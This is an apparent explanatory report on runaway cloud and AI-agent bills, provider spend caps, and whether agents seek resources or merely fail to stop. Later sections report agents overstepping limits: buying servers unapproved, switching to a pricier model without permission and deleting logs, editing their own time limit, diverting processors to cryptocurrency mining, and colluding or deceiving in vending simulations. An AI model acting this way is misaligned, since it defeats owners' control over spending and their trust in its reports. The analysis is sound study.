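A limit of 16 steps allows 16 runs if each run sends one message that starts another run, 65,535 if each sends two, and more than a quadrillion if each sends ten. Milkie Way's program branched like this because each page could contain many links, so such a limit would hardly have reduced its bill.

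Some loops are intentional. A function might fetch a long list from another company one page at a time, triggering itself for each page, and loop detection would stop it after about 16 pages. AWS therefore lets customers turn detection off for a particular function, which then has no protection if the list never ends.

### Why providers were slow to offer caps

A hard cap on spending would limit the bill whatever the cause, including branching loops and floods of requests from strangers. For years the large providers left customers to build their own caps. Google's standard budgets only send alerts, but Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts* explains how a customer can use those alerts to trigger a program that disables billing. eWeek's *Google Cloud Budget Notification Feature Helps Customers Limit Costs* suggested stopping only some computing as a project neared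 its budget and leaving storage running. Either way, the program acts on late billing data. Milkie Way's founder concluded that Google's suggested shut-off would start only after the money was gone.

The main objection to a cap is that it can shut down a working business. A shop's costs rise when it has more customers, so a cap is most likely to take effect on one of its best days. The clothes seller whose advertising budget Meta spent in 2023 had set the budget high for the same reason. A shop that earns $3,000 an hour would lose $12,000 in a four-hour shutdown, which could easily be more than the cap saved.

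A cap can also threaten the customer's data. The provider can stop computing charges by refusing new requests, but stored files cost money every hour even if nobody opens them, and the provider would have to delete them to stop that charge. Unless the cap lets storage charges continue, a company could lose its records over a few dollars.

Customers who wanted caps replied that alerts often came too late. In a 2026 case described by Tom's Hardware, a Google Cloud customer named Davies had a $7 budget but received a bill of about $18,000 after an attacker found an AI service he had published. The alert came the next morning, when Google had already charged A$10,000 to his card. In a discussion quoted by InfoQ, former AWS employee Magnus Eriksson argued that a company devoted to its customers would make billing at least "semi realtime".

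Faster billing would shrink the overshoot but not remove it, since no provider can add up every charge the moment a customer incurs it. Some customers think the provider should pay for any charges above the cap. They point to trading platforms that, for a fee, guarantee the price at which a customer's stop order will sell. Making the provider pay would give it a reason to bill faster, but it would also have to cover losses caused by customers' own mistakes.

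For some purchases, the provider could show the customer an estimated price and wait for confirmation. This would work for searches of a large public dataset, where the price depends on how much data a search reads, which the provider can estimate in advance. After two hours of such searches led to a $14,000 charge, Tim suggested in *Warning* that the dataset's website warn people more clearly about the cost. Someone who works on the dataset estimated that the searches read about 2.5 petabytes. Asking for confirmation wouldn't have helped Pocwierz or Netlify's customer, because strangers sent the requests and each one cost a tiny fraction of a cent.

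In October 2026, *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* (Willison, 2026) argued that paid online services should cut customers off at a set monthly amount unless the customer opts out. A warning e-mail doesn't help someone who is asleep, and AI agents have made it much easier to set up services that cost money. Willison accepted that businesses don't want their services to fail, but expected most to prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. Businesses that disagree could tick a prominent box to remove the cap and accept the charges.

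Willison offers no evidence for that expectation, and it is probably wrong for a busy shop. But a default mainly affects people who never change their settings. A company with a busy shop can probably afford staff who will find the box, while a student or a three-person start-up is less likely to know the risk exists. A default cap would protect these smaller customers, who can least afford the losses. A new business could still lose sales if it suddenly became popular before anyone changed the setting.

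Some smaller hosts offered automatic spending cutoffs before the large ones did. Vercel, which hosts websites, lets customers on its Pro plan pause all their projects automatically once spending reaches an amount they choose.

### Google's Spend Caps

*Next-gen FinOps for the AI era* (McMullin and Gupta, 2026) announced Google Cloud's Spend Caps in April, and a public preview opened in late July. A customer chooses one service within one project and sets a monthly amount. When estimated costs pass that amount, Google blocks new use of the service but deletes nothing. Other services and projects keep running.

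*Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) promised at launch that caps on AI services would take effect within minutes. Google can do this because it estimates the cost of these services from list prices instead of waiting for the final bill. For any service without a quick estimate, the cap depends on normal billing data, which can be more than a day late.

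The customer pays for anything spent before the cap takes effect, so Google Cloud advises setting it a little below the real limit. Requests already in progress finish and add to the bill. Storage and other fixed charges continue too.

Customers can cap only four services, two of which run programs and two of which provide AI models. They can't cap the Firestore database, even through Firebase, the Google product Milkie Way used to access it. A cap on Cloud Run would still have helped Milkie Way, because blocking new requests to the program would have ended its database reads. The savings would have depended on how quickly the cap acted. At the peak rate of $600 a minute, a cap that took ten minutes to act would have allowed $6,000 in charges, and one that waited a day for billing data would have been useless.

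Two of the rules for restarting a service could lead to unexpected charges. A cap lifts automatically on the first day of the next month, so a faulty program that is still running can spend the same amount again. And a customer who lifts a cap by hand to get a website working, without also raising the amount, has no cap for the rest of the month, even if the fault hasn't been fixed.

### Amazon's spend limits

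AWS announced its own limits on 16 September 2026. They cover a whole project, so the customer doesn't have to guess which service will overspend. When a project reaches its monthly limit, AWS stops everything in it and keeps the data. The customer has to raise the limit to restart the project, and if they do nothing for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes its data.

| | Google Cloud Spend Caps | AWS spend limits |
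|---|---|---|
| What the cap covers | One of four services, in one project | Everything in one project |
| Speed | Minutes for AI services; typically up to a day, sometimes longer, for services without quick estimates | AWS gives no figure |
| Spending past the cap | The customer pays | AWS appears to pay |
| Stored data | Google keeps it and charges for storage | AWS deletes it after 90 days without action |
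| Restart | Next month, or when the customer lifts the cap | When the customer raises the limit |
| Who can use it | Direct customers, in a public preview | A limited number of customers on paid plans |

AWS describes the limit as the most a customer will pay each month for a project, before tax. Its instructions for restarting a project mention use "that was not charged", which suggests that AWS does not bill for use above the limit. But to restart in the same month, a customer must set a new limit high enough to include that uncharged use, and may then have to pay for it.

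AWS doesn't publish how quickly a spend limit takes effect. It classifies spend limits as a type of AWS budget, and it usually updates budget figures every 8 to 12 hours. If the limits rely on the same figures, an agent spending $270 an hour, like the one that tried to scan DN42, could spend more than $3,000 between updates, which either AWS or the customer would have to pay.

Customers can also choose three earlier controls, which take effect about seven, five and four days before AWS expects a project to reach its limit. The first stops new purchases, the second pauses idle machines and the third shuts down whatever costs most. They suit a project that is slowly going over budget, but a loop can spend the month's money in an hour, without days of warning.

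The third control can also do the kind of damage that made providers wary of caps. AWS terminates an expensive server after saving a copy of its disks. If the expensive item is reserved capacity for a customised AI model, AWS deletes the model itself, and the customer has to train it again. A stopped database still incurs storage charges and restarts automatically after seven days, though AWS stops it again if the project is still close to its limit.

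The minimum limit is $20 or AWS's estimate of the project's likely spending, whichever is higher. AWS sets this minimum so that normal variations in spending don't shut a project down. But the estimate includes the machines already running, so a customer who notices runaway spending has to shut some of them down before setting a low limit.

Both companies leave their caps off by default, although Willison wants them on. A customer has to know the cap exists and set an amount before anything goes wrong. After the attack, Davies found nine Google Cloud safety features that should have prevented the bill, all switched off by default.

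## AI agents that overspent, 2023 to 2026

An AI agent runs up charges for every call to the language model that drives it, and its actions can add other charges, such as for servers or paid data. Different companies often bill for the two, so an owner who caps one may leave the other uncapped. A limit on model calls would not have capped what the DN42 agent spent on servers in May 2026.

Even an agent that works properly can cost a surprising amount. The software firm PostHog has an agent that installs its product for new customers in about ten minutes, and PostHog's *How we caught our AI agent embezzling tokens* puts the cost at $6.67 a run. A new customer is worth much more than that, so for a long time nobody questioned the cost. PostHog eventually traced the agent's calls one by one to see where the money went.

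### Why each step can cost more than the last

A language model keeps no memory between calls. To continue a task, the agent's software usually resends the model's instructions, along with all the agent's earlier actions and their results. Each step therefore lengthens the text the model has to read at the next step, and the provider charges for reading it, as Unimon's *What Is a Token Trap?* explains.

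If the first step reads a tokens and every step adds d more, then step n reads a + (n − 1)d tokens, and the first n steps together read

na + dn(n − 1)/2.

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions, each step adds 2,000 tokens, and the provider charges $5 per million tokens read. Each step then costs one cent more than the one before.

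| Step | Tokens read at that step | Cost of that step | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| 10 | 23,000 | $0.12 | $0.70 |
| 100 | 203,000 | $1.02 | $52 |
| 200 | 403,000 | $2.02 | $204 |

The second hundred steps cost nearly three times as much as the first hundred. An owner who estimated the total by doubling the bill after 100 steps would expect to pay $104, about half the actual amount. Limiting the number of steps is a poor way to limit spending, because the cost depends on how much text each step returns. If each step added 4,000 tokens instead of 2,000, the same 200 steps would cost $403.

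The provider also charges for the text the model writes, at a higher price per token, but that charge doesn't necessarily grow with each step. In one first-person account, *400 Million Tokens Burned Overnight*, a group of four agents made 5,080 requests in about 15 hours. They read about 400 million tokens and wrote about 3 million, an average of 79,000 read and 600 written per request. The owner discovered the problem on a Sunday morning, when the day's total had reached 262 million tokens, compared with about 100 million on a normal heavy day. By the next morning the agents had read another 134 million.

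A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the text an agent sends it eventually stops growing. The agent's software then has to cut old text or replace it with a summary, and either can cause problems. Khan quotes a developer of one agent framework who decided against cutting because "that would introduce silent errors". Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, summarises long conversations, and in two of the cases Khan collected, the summarising went into a loop. One user lost $235 in four days. Many providers discount text they have recently processed, which makes a long run cheaper, but the bill still grows faster than the number of steps.

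### Khan's catalogue of overruns

Khan collected these cases from GitHub, a site where programmers publish software and users report faults in it. Khan chose 21 projects for building or running agents. Each had at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and either offered some kind of budget setting or had a fault report about overspending. Khan then searched the projects' fault reports for terms such as "runaway", "infinite loop" and "token limit".

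Khan kept 110 of 167 candidates. Each had to state a loss in money or tokens, describe how the failure happened, or include an admission of the problem from the software's maintainers. Khan counts 63 of the 110 as confirmed overruns. In another 28, maintainers acknowledged that a spending control was missing or broken. The other 19 consist of 14 requests for such a control and five borderline cases.

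Khan sorted all 110 cases, not just the confirmed overruns, into eight mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Cases | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Costs that the software fails to show or count properly | 22 | 9 |
| Growth in the text the model has to read | 13 | 7 |
| Extra costs from stored data | 13 | 5 |
| No working limit on total spending | 12 | 6 |
| Agents passing work to other agents | 11 | 6 |
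| Settings that the software silently drops before they reach the provider | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media that inflate the text | 6 | 2 |

Some of these can make a single call very expensive. In one case, a component that monitored an agent's work read up to 2 million tokens in one call, which would cost $10 at the price in the example above. In another, the software converted one image into text 31 times as long as the model could read.

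When agents share work, the usual problem is timing. Suppose two agents draw on a budget with $10 left. Both check the balance before either spends, and then each spends $8, for a total of $16.

It is less clear that retry loops are the most common mechanism. Khan had a second person sort the cases independently, and the two agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.44 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). If both people used the eight categories about equally often, they put roughly 51% of cases in the same category. They agreed much better on faults in showing or counting costs (0.78), so the count of 22 cases there is more reliable than the count of 27 retry loops. A single incident can easily fit two categories, since an agent that keeps retrying usually also rereads a growing text.

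The two people agreed strongly, at 0.84, on whether each case was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's comment or a request for a new feature. This gives the catalogue some support but doesn't directly confirm the count of 63, which comes from a separate grouping. Khan warns that the line between an overrun and a feature request is the least certain part of the sorting.

The catalogue cannot show how often agents overspend. Khan looked for projects with signs of budget trouble and then for reports of it, so the absence of trouble-free projects is not evidence that they are rare. As a partial check, Khan also examined 20 popular agent projects chosen without regard to budgets and found likely cases in 12 of them. Only one person sorted that second group, often from little more than a title and a first comment. Cases rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but many more people were using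 agents by then.

Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it. This is almost inevitable in a collection of complaints, because users whose limits worked have little reason to report a fault. Repair times are more informative. Maintainers fixed several faults within a day or two of a report, although one in handling growing text stayed open for more than 13 months.

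Most of the losses were small. The largest reported loss was €2,000 (about $2,150), which was most of the money lost in the catalogued cases. Businesses seldom describe large losses in public fault reports, and the catalogue excludes commercial products with private code, so it probably misses the worst incidents.

### The agent that wanted to scan a hobby network

The DN42 bill was about three times the largest loss in Khan's catalogue. Lan Tian, who runs part of the network, published the most direct account of the incident. On 9 May 2026 the agent asked DN42's volunteers to register it, because its instructions barred it from writing code in the project's files. It said it had a deadline because the user's AWS key would expire the following week.

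The operator had therefore restricted the agent's writing, which volunteers would have reviewed anyway, but not its purchases. The expiry date did limit how long the agent could keep buying. At the average rate of about $270 an hour, a week of purchases would have cost roughly $45,000.

The volunteers told the agent to read the registration guide and ask its owner for permission. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026) reports that later that day the agent proposed to scan an entire block of private internet addresses every hour, at 100 gigabits per second, and that it rented five large servers to do so. Cross (2026) notes in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* that each server had 192 gigabytes of memory and that no person had to approve the purchase.

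The plan could not have worked on any budget. The block contains 2¹²⁰ addresses, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶. If the agent sent each address one 50-byte message at the full 100 gigabits per second, a single scan would take more than 10²⁰ years, about ten billion times the age of the universe. Unlike an agent in a retry loop, which repeats a step that might have worked, this agent bought equipment for a job it could have ruled out with a short calculation.

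Much of the bill probably came from the duplicate servers, the supporting services and the data traffic, some of which DN42 members generated on purpose. Spread over five machines for 24 hours, $6,531 comes to about $54 per machine per hour, far more than a server of that size normally costs.

DN42's members noticed the agent within a minute of its first message and discussed it all day. One thought the mention of AWS and a deadline sounded like a scam. The members couldn't see the bill. The operator could, but stopped the agent only after about a day, citing the cost. About an hour later, the network's mailing list received a message about the bill with a request for donations. AWS then cut the bill by 71%, to $1,894.

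These amounts are precise, but the evidence for them is limited. Kelly, who writes for the software vendor Waxell, points out that the original request can only be read after signing in and that the mailing list's public archive doesn't contain the message about the bill. The figures come from Lan Tian's account and from what the operator told people, and the operator, who was asking for donations, had a reason to report a large bill. The evidence for the agent's behaviour is stronger because many people on the network saw it.

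### An accounting agent and one corrupt value

In September 2026, Mandiant reported the case of a ledger agent that spent about $50,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*). Mandiant investigates security failures for its clients, so it is a stronger source than an anonymous post, but it did not name the company.

The company had let the agent read and change its internal billing databases to reconcile the ledger. The agent could also make paid calls with no limit on their number, so it made more than 15,000 in under an hour while trying to fix one corrupt value. Churchill adds that the loop disrupted live business transactions. Churchill argues that the agent needed to read the ledger and perhaps suggest changes, and that without permission to change the databases, the same loop would have wasted money but not disrupted transactions.

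The bill of about $50,000 works out at $3.33 a call. At $5 per million tokens, $3.33 pays for a model to read about 670,000 tokens, the length of several novels. Either each call sent the model an enormous amount of text, or the calls also went to other paid services. The agent also averaged more than four calls a second. A model usually takes longer than a quarter of a second to read that much text, so the agent was probably making many calls at once.

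Churchill suggests that a rate limit could have stopped the agent at call two hundred. At the average price per call, the company would have lost about $670. Churchill does not say who noticed the loop or whether the company got any money back. The business disruption may have cost more than the calls, but there is no published figure for it.

### The $47,000 loop

People who write about the cost of agents often repeat a story about two agents that spent $47,000 talking to each other in a loop. The story seems to come from a single first-person blog post from late 2025, and no invoice, log or statement from a named company appears to support it. If every version comes from that post, the retellings are not additional evidence.

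A $47,000 bill is at least possible. At $5 per million tokens, the four agents that read 400 million tokens in 15 hours would have cost about $2,000, or $133 an hour. A loop running at that rate would reach $47,000 in about two weeks, if its owner ignored the bill for all of that time, as some owners do. The two agents that testers kept talking for nine days in *Agents of Chaos* used far less, only about 60,000 tokens, which would cost 30 cents at the same price.

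The $47,000 figure also appears in an unrelated story. DZone's *I Watched an AI Agent Fabricate $47,000 in Expenses* describes an agent that processed receipts for an unnamed company. When it couldn't read a faded or handwritten receipt, it made up a plausible restaurant. After three weeks, an accountant found 340 of these entries, worth just over $47,000. This was false bookkeeping, with no loop or runaway purchases, but anyone who remembers only "an AI agent" and "$47,000" could mistake it for confirmation of the first story.

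An exact dollar figure does not prove that an incident happened. In June 2026, Willison (2026) shared a spoof incident report by Andrew Nesbitt in which two AI reviewers from rival companies argue about whether a piece of software is malicious. They post 340 comments and spend $41,255 before the finance department cuts them off. The report is openly hypothetical, but if someone copied that passage without the label, it would look at least as well documented as the $47,000 loop.

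Some large AI bills are not caused by agents. InfoQ mentions a three-person agency that AWS billed $14,000 for one day's use of Anthropic's Claude models. Attackers had stolen the agency's access keys and used them to run the models. An invoice total is not enough to identify whether an agent, a thief or an ordinary customer spent the money, which requires a log of the individual calls.

The $47,000 story may well be true, but outsiders can't check what the agents were doing or what limits they had. It therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents loop or to work out which control would have stopped this loop. The DN42 and accounting cases have gaps, but they are better evidence on both questions.

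### What is new about an agent's spending

Most of the mechanisms in Khan's table resemble those behind the Knight Capital or Milkie Way failures. Knight's router kept sending orders because it had lost the counter that tracked when an order was complete. Similarly, the accounting agent had no rule for giving up on a record. Milkie Way's program multiplied by following links, much as agents multiply by handing work to other agents. Knight also had a $2 million limit that was not connected to anything, so it had no effect, like a setting that agent software drops before it reaches the provider.

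The older programs could spend only on things their owners had picked in advance. The mutual fund's program sold one futures contract, Meta's system bought adverts, and Milkie Way's program rented more copies of itself and read from its own database. These programs could get the amount, the price or the timing wrong. The DN42 agent also chose what to buy, and it made a bad first purchase before any loop began, which even a perfect stopping condition would not have prevented.

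This makes some older limits harder to use. A broker can block an unusually large order because it knows what a normal order looks like, and a shop can set a minimum price for each product. But the owner of an agent may not know what the agent will buy until it buys it. The owner can allow only certain purchases, such as small servers, or cap the total. A cap limits spending whatever the agent buys, but it doesn't help the agent choose better purchases. With a cap of $100, the DN42 agent would have run out of money in about 22 minutes at its average rate and still had no index.

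An agent may also be able to choose how much its work costs. In *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, Cross (2026) describes an agent running on an early test version of an OpenAI model on 10 July 2026. Its task was to check a user interface. According to Cross, it started 826 further tasks, switched to a more expensive model without permission, and went on to work on servers, login systems and a software release. Cross estimates the cost at $78,000, or about $94 a task, and says there were no spending caps or alerts.

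This case needs more caution than the other two because it rests on Cross's report alone, the amount is an estimate, and the agent is said to have deleted most of its own logs. If the account is right, the agent raised its costs both by adding tasks and by paying more per token. A $100 limit on each task would have allowed the average task, and only a limit on the total for all 826 tasks would have stopped the spending.

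Overspending accounts for a fairly small share of the known incidents in which AI agents caused harm. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* classifies 137 incidents of real harm. It lists 19 cases of financial harm in its text but only 10 in its chart, so the share is either 14% or 7%, and that includes trading losses as well as runaway bills. Agents deleted data or destroyed code in about half of the incidents. Like Khan, Cyera could count only reported incidents, and a company can hide an embarrassing bill more easily than an outage.

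## Do agents seek more resources or only fail to stop? Evidence since 2024

The accounting agent that made more than 15,000 paid calls because of one corrupt value seems to have had nothing to stop it. An older argument in AI theory predicts a different kind of overspending, in which a capable agent gathers money and computing power because they help with whatever task it has. The difference matters to an owner because a working limit ends a loop, but an agent with a reason to gather resources might look for a way around it. Since 2024 a few incidents have seemed to support the argument, while others look more like confusion, poor judgement or instructions that didn't say when to stop.

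### Why almost any goal is a reason to gather resources

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", including drives to acquire resources and to use them efficiently. He defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument further. More computing power would help both a program that designs bridges and one that looks for new medicines. We can therefore predict that a capable agent will have a reason to get computing power even if we don't know its goal. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. On his view, an agent gathers resources as a means to something else, much as people file tax returns to avoid trouble and not from any urge to file them.

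An agent with a modest goal can still have a reason to seek more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count, and then check again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent has a reason to continue as long as checking has no downside for it.

Suppose a finished job is worth $1,000, there is a 1% chance that an error has made it worthless, and each check halves that chance. The value of check number n is then

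$10 / 2ⁿ,

or $5 for the first check, $2.50 for the second, $1.25 for the third and about 63 cents for the fourth. If a check costs $1 and the agent counts that cost, it stops after three. If the owner pays and the agent's goal leaves out the bill, it never stops.

From the outside, that agent looks the same as one with a missing stopping condition. Owners also often leave cost out of their instructions. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for "the best app you can" with a list of features but doesn't mention money, although the user certainly cares about it.

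The argument that agents will seek resources is about capable agents. Bostrom thought that a more intelligent agent would be more likely to recognise the reasons to gather resources, and that an agent with no easy way to gather them might not try. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, calls such arguments "intuitively compelling" but "primarily philosophical". Omohundro also argued that agents would use resources efficiently. An agent that valued money as a means would try not to waste it, so an agent that spends $50,000 on one ledger entry is a poor example of resource-seeking.

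### Bostrom's reading of the Flash Crash

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) called his discussion of the 2010 Flash Crash a digression. The trading programs were not particularly intelligent, and he considered their threat "fundamentally different" from that of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

He still drew three lessons from it. Simple programs can interact in ways nobody expects. Skilled people can give a program a rule based on a normally sound assumption, such as that heavy trading means plenty of buyers, and the program will keep following the rule after the assumption fails. And automation helped end the crash as well as cause it, because the exchange had set up its pause in advance, knowing that people would be too slow to order one in time. Researchers still disagree about how much the pause contributed to the recovery.

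Bostrom, one of the main proponents of the resource argument, did not use the crash as an example of it, but he did say that the theme of a program following a sensible rule too far would come up again later in the book. The mutual fund's program had fewer options than the agents he worried about. It could sell 75,000 contracts faster or slower, but it could not get more contracts or change its own instructions.

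### Telling the two explanations apart

The size of the bill is weak evidence for either explanation, because a faulty loop also uses a lot of resources. Better evidence is whether the agent obtained resources its task did not need, especially ones it could use later, such as money, spare servers or access to other systems. Even then, the agent may just have planned badly. The DN42 agent, for example, rented five large servers for a scan that no number of servers could have completed.

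Another useful sign is whether the agent acted to loosen a limit. Knight Capital's router went past a $2 million limit only because nobody had connected the limit to it. An agent that rewrites its own limit has done something the router could not do. But programmers also often raise limits for good reasons, so a single edit doesn't show a general tendency to seek more resources.

The best test is to add a stopping condition and run the agent again. This should end the problem if the agent only failed to stop, but an agent with a reason to gather resources may try to get them another way. Owners rarely run this test because they usually just shut the agent down after a large bill.

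Engineers did something similar with a program that controlled an experimental fusion reactor. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the case, based on an interview with Martin Riedmiller, one of the lead researchers. The program had learned by trial and error to keep the reactor's plasma (hot gas) stable, partly by using coils meant for another purpose, which strained the machine. It used them because its goal didn't account for the strain. The team took those coils out of its control and retrained it, and it kept the plasma stable without them. The program had no way to get the coils back, so the case doesn't show what an agent with more options would have done.

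### An AI researcher that changed its own time limit

In 2024, researchers at the company Sakana AI and two universities built the AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to do machine learning research. It proposes an idea, writes and runs code for an experiment, and writes a paper about the results. The researchers gave each experiment two hours to run. They told Dharna and colleagues that the system occasionally tried to get more time.

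In one run, the AI Scientist edited its experiment so that the program started itself again. Each new copy did the same until the program crashed. In another run, the experiment exceeded its two-hour limit, and the AI Scientist tried to raise the limit to four hours instead of making the code faster.

The copies are an ordinary runaway process. They multiplied without bringing the experiment any closer to completion.

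The change to the time limit is better evidence for resource-seeking, since the system acted to loosen a limit and more time would have helped with its task. But it needed that time, and it tried to take two more hours, not an unlimited amount. Programmers also often raise the limit when a test runs out of time, and language models learn from their code, so a copied habit could explain the edit as well as a general strategy of seeking resources could.

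The researchers describe these attempts as "sneaky" but easy to spot and patch. The attempts can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is, because the AI Scientist produced hundreds of papers in a week and *AI Finds A Way* collects 26 stories chosen for being surprising. Jeff Clune worked on both the AI Scientist and the collection, so this is the developers' own account. The account does show that the time limit was not a hard cap, because the AI Scientist could edit the code that contained it.

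### Processors diverted to mining cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow*, a December 2025 paper, describes training an AI agent called ROME on Alibaba Cloud servers. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of forbidden traffic from those servers. Some of it looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform calculations to earn digital coins.

The team first suspected a badly configured server or an intruder. But the traffic returned at irregular intervals over several runs, consistently while the agent was using tools and running code. The agent's logs showed it starting the steps that led to the traffic. The team found that the agent had used some of the project's graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, for mining and had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer.

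None of the agent's tasks included or required mining, so this case shows more clearly than the AI Scientist's that an agent can use resources for something its task did not need. The agent also acted outside the closed environment it was supposed to work in. The mining recurred in several runs, but that is not the same as continuing after a repair.

The paper calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. That doesn't explain why the agent started mining, since it's unclear why training would have rewarded mining if it didn't help with any task. In Bostrom's argument, an agent gathers resources to use for its goal. This agent took processors away from its own training to earn coins it had no obvious way to spend. The case for resource-seeking would be much stronger if the agent had used the coins to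 rent more computers for its tasks.

There are also more mundane explanations. The agent might have installed software with a hidden mining program, or followed instructions planted in text it read. The logs make a conventional intruder unlikely, but they would also show the agent starting the process if it had installed infected software. The team later built data for testing and training agents against such behaviour.

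### Shops that gave their money away

If agents tend to accumulate money, the tendency should be easiest to see in an agent told to make a profit. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). Its instructions, some of which are quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, were to generate profits and not to order far more than about 30 of each product. They also warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

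The agent, nicknamed Claudius, lost money. Employees talked it into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. It was good at finding suppliers, but Anthropic concluded that it made too many mistakes to run the shop.

Claudius seems to have agreed to requests that a shopkeeper should turn down, which is a failure of judgement. An agent intent on gathering money would have refused to sell the cubes so cheaply, and Claudius did not get stuck in a loop.

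Another agent, which ran a kiosk at a newspaper's offices, had trouble with buying rather than selling. Futurism reports that it started with $1,000 and ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The fish was not a resource in Bostrom's sense, which means something that helps with almost any goal.

An agent can fail to accumulate money because it is bad at business, so these losses don't show that a more capable agent would behave the same way. In December 2025, Anthropic published the results of a second phase of its shop experiment. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, newer models and better tools had made the shop profitable, though people could still manipulate it. Because the models and tools both changed, the result doesn't show which made the shop profitable.

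### Newer models that made money the wrong way

Backlund and Petersson had already simulated the job in *Vending-Bench* (2025). An agent runs a vending machine, e-mailing suppliers, researching products and checking its stock and balance. It instructs a second agent to do physical work such as loading the machine and collecting cash. Each action takes simulated time. A later version runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model's score on this version is its average over five runs.

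By 2026 the problems in these simulations went beyond lost money. Andon Labs reported in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) that three earlier Claude models, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, had shown "deceptive and power-seeking behavior". It said Opus 4.8 had behaved better, but the new Claude Fable 5 was a step back. Andon Labs thinks models misbehave when their training rewards it, and then find ways to justify it.

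In another test, three models ran competing vending machines on a simulated San Francisco street and could e-mail each other under false names. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models began coordinating their prices. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

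This behaviour is worrying, but it isn't good evidence for the resource argument, because making money was the assigned task. A better test would make money useful without making it the goal. For example, an agent could have $5,000 and instructions to keep 30 products in stock for a year. If it raised prices and built up a large balance it didn't need, that would support Omohundro and Bostrom's argument.

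The 2026 results weaken the idea that agents are too incompetent to accumulate money, though many still do it badly. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year in the single-machine version. That version has no price competition, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's balance. *AutoVend* (2026) tested five agents, each managing 20 machines and a shared warehouse, and four did worse than simple stock-control rules.

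*RSI Arena* (2026) had ten agents train language models for people to compare, a task where more computing power would probably have helped. Each agent had 72 hours and an allowance of 500 hours on a graphics processor. Two went over 500 hours, but only after receiving credit for a storage fault. The other eight stayed below the allowance. This is only slight evidence against resource-seeking, because agents may stay within an allowance when they have no way to exceed it.

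### Two agents that kept each other busy

The clearest evidence that agents fail to stop comes from *Agents of Chaos* by Shapira and colleagues, in which two agents exchanged messages for nine days. A tester who did not own the agents had told each to answer the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question, so the conversation had no natural end.

In an earlier attempt, the same two agents had stopped on their own. The tester had only asked one to compare notes with the other about recent projects. One agent mistook its own messages for those of another copy of itself and began posting its source code, but it corrected the mistake and ended the conversation after about six minutes. The topics also differed, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but the instruction to keep asking questions is the most likely reason the later exchange lasted so long.

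Over the nine days, the agents also took on new work. They designed a system for coordinating with each other, and one set up a background job to check for messages indefinitely. Shapira and colleagues point out that agents may use resources on tasks nobody intended, even without an attacker. The agent that set up the background job had instructions to reply whenever a message arrived, and checking for messages is a reasonable way to do that, so the job need not have been an attempt to secure computing time. If someone ended the conversation but forgot the job, it would keep running. Behaviour that continues after a repair can therefore also mean that the repair was incomplete.

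One of these two agents was the one that had earlier left two endless scripts running to monitor a file. When the tester asked what would happen with ten files, the agent listed "Resource waste" among the likely problems, but it did not stop the scripts and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

In a separate test, a researcher asked two agents to remember all their conversations with her, and each kept a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten e-mails with attachments of about 10 megabytes, until the mail server stopped working. The agents did not warn their owner about their storage use. They gained nothing from the full server, and the growth came directly from the researcher's requests.

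### Which explanation fits which cases

The case for resource-seeking rests mainly on the AI Scientist's time limit and ROME's mining. Another example might be the OpenAI agent that reportedly started 826 further tasks and switched to a more expensive model without permission, but that account has only one source. Supporters can add that the argument predicts more of this behaviour as agents become more capable, so its rarity in weaker agents doesn't refute the argument. That is fair, but it also means that today's incidents can't do much to test it.

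Failure to stop explains more of the incidents than resource-seeking does, and it requires fewer assumptions. It explains the accounting agent, the nine-day exchange, the AI Scientist's copies and the retry loops in Khan's catalogue. Knight's router and Milkie Way's program failed in much the same way, and neither could plan to acquire anything. These failures also tended to cost the owner money without giving the agent anything useful. But a missing stopping condition doesn't explain why the AI Scientist edited its time limit, and it explains the mining even less well.

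On this evidence, most overspending by agents is a failure to stop. The best example of an agent seeking more of a resource because it would help is the time limit case, in which the agent sought more time. The mining remains unexplained. No owner in these incidents ran the most useful test, which is to repair the fault, leave the agent other ways to get resources and run it again.

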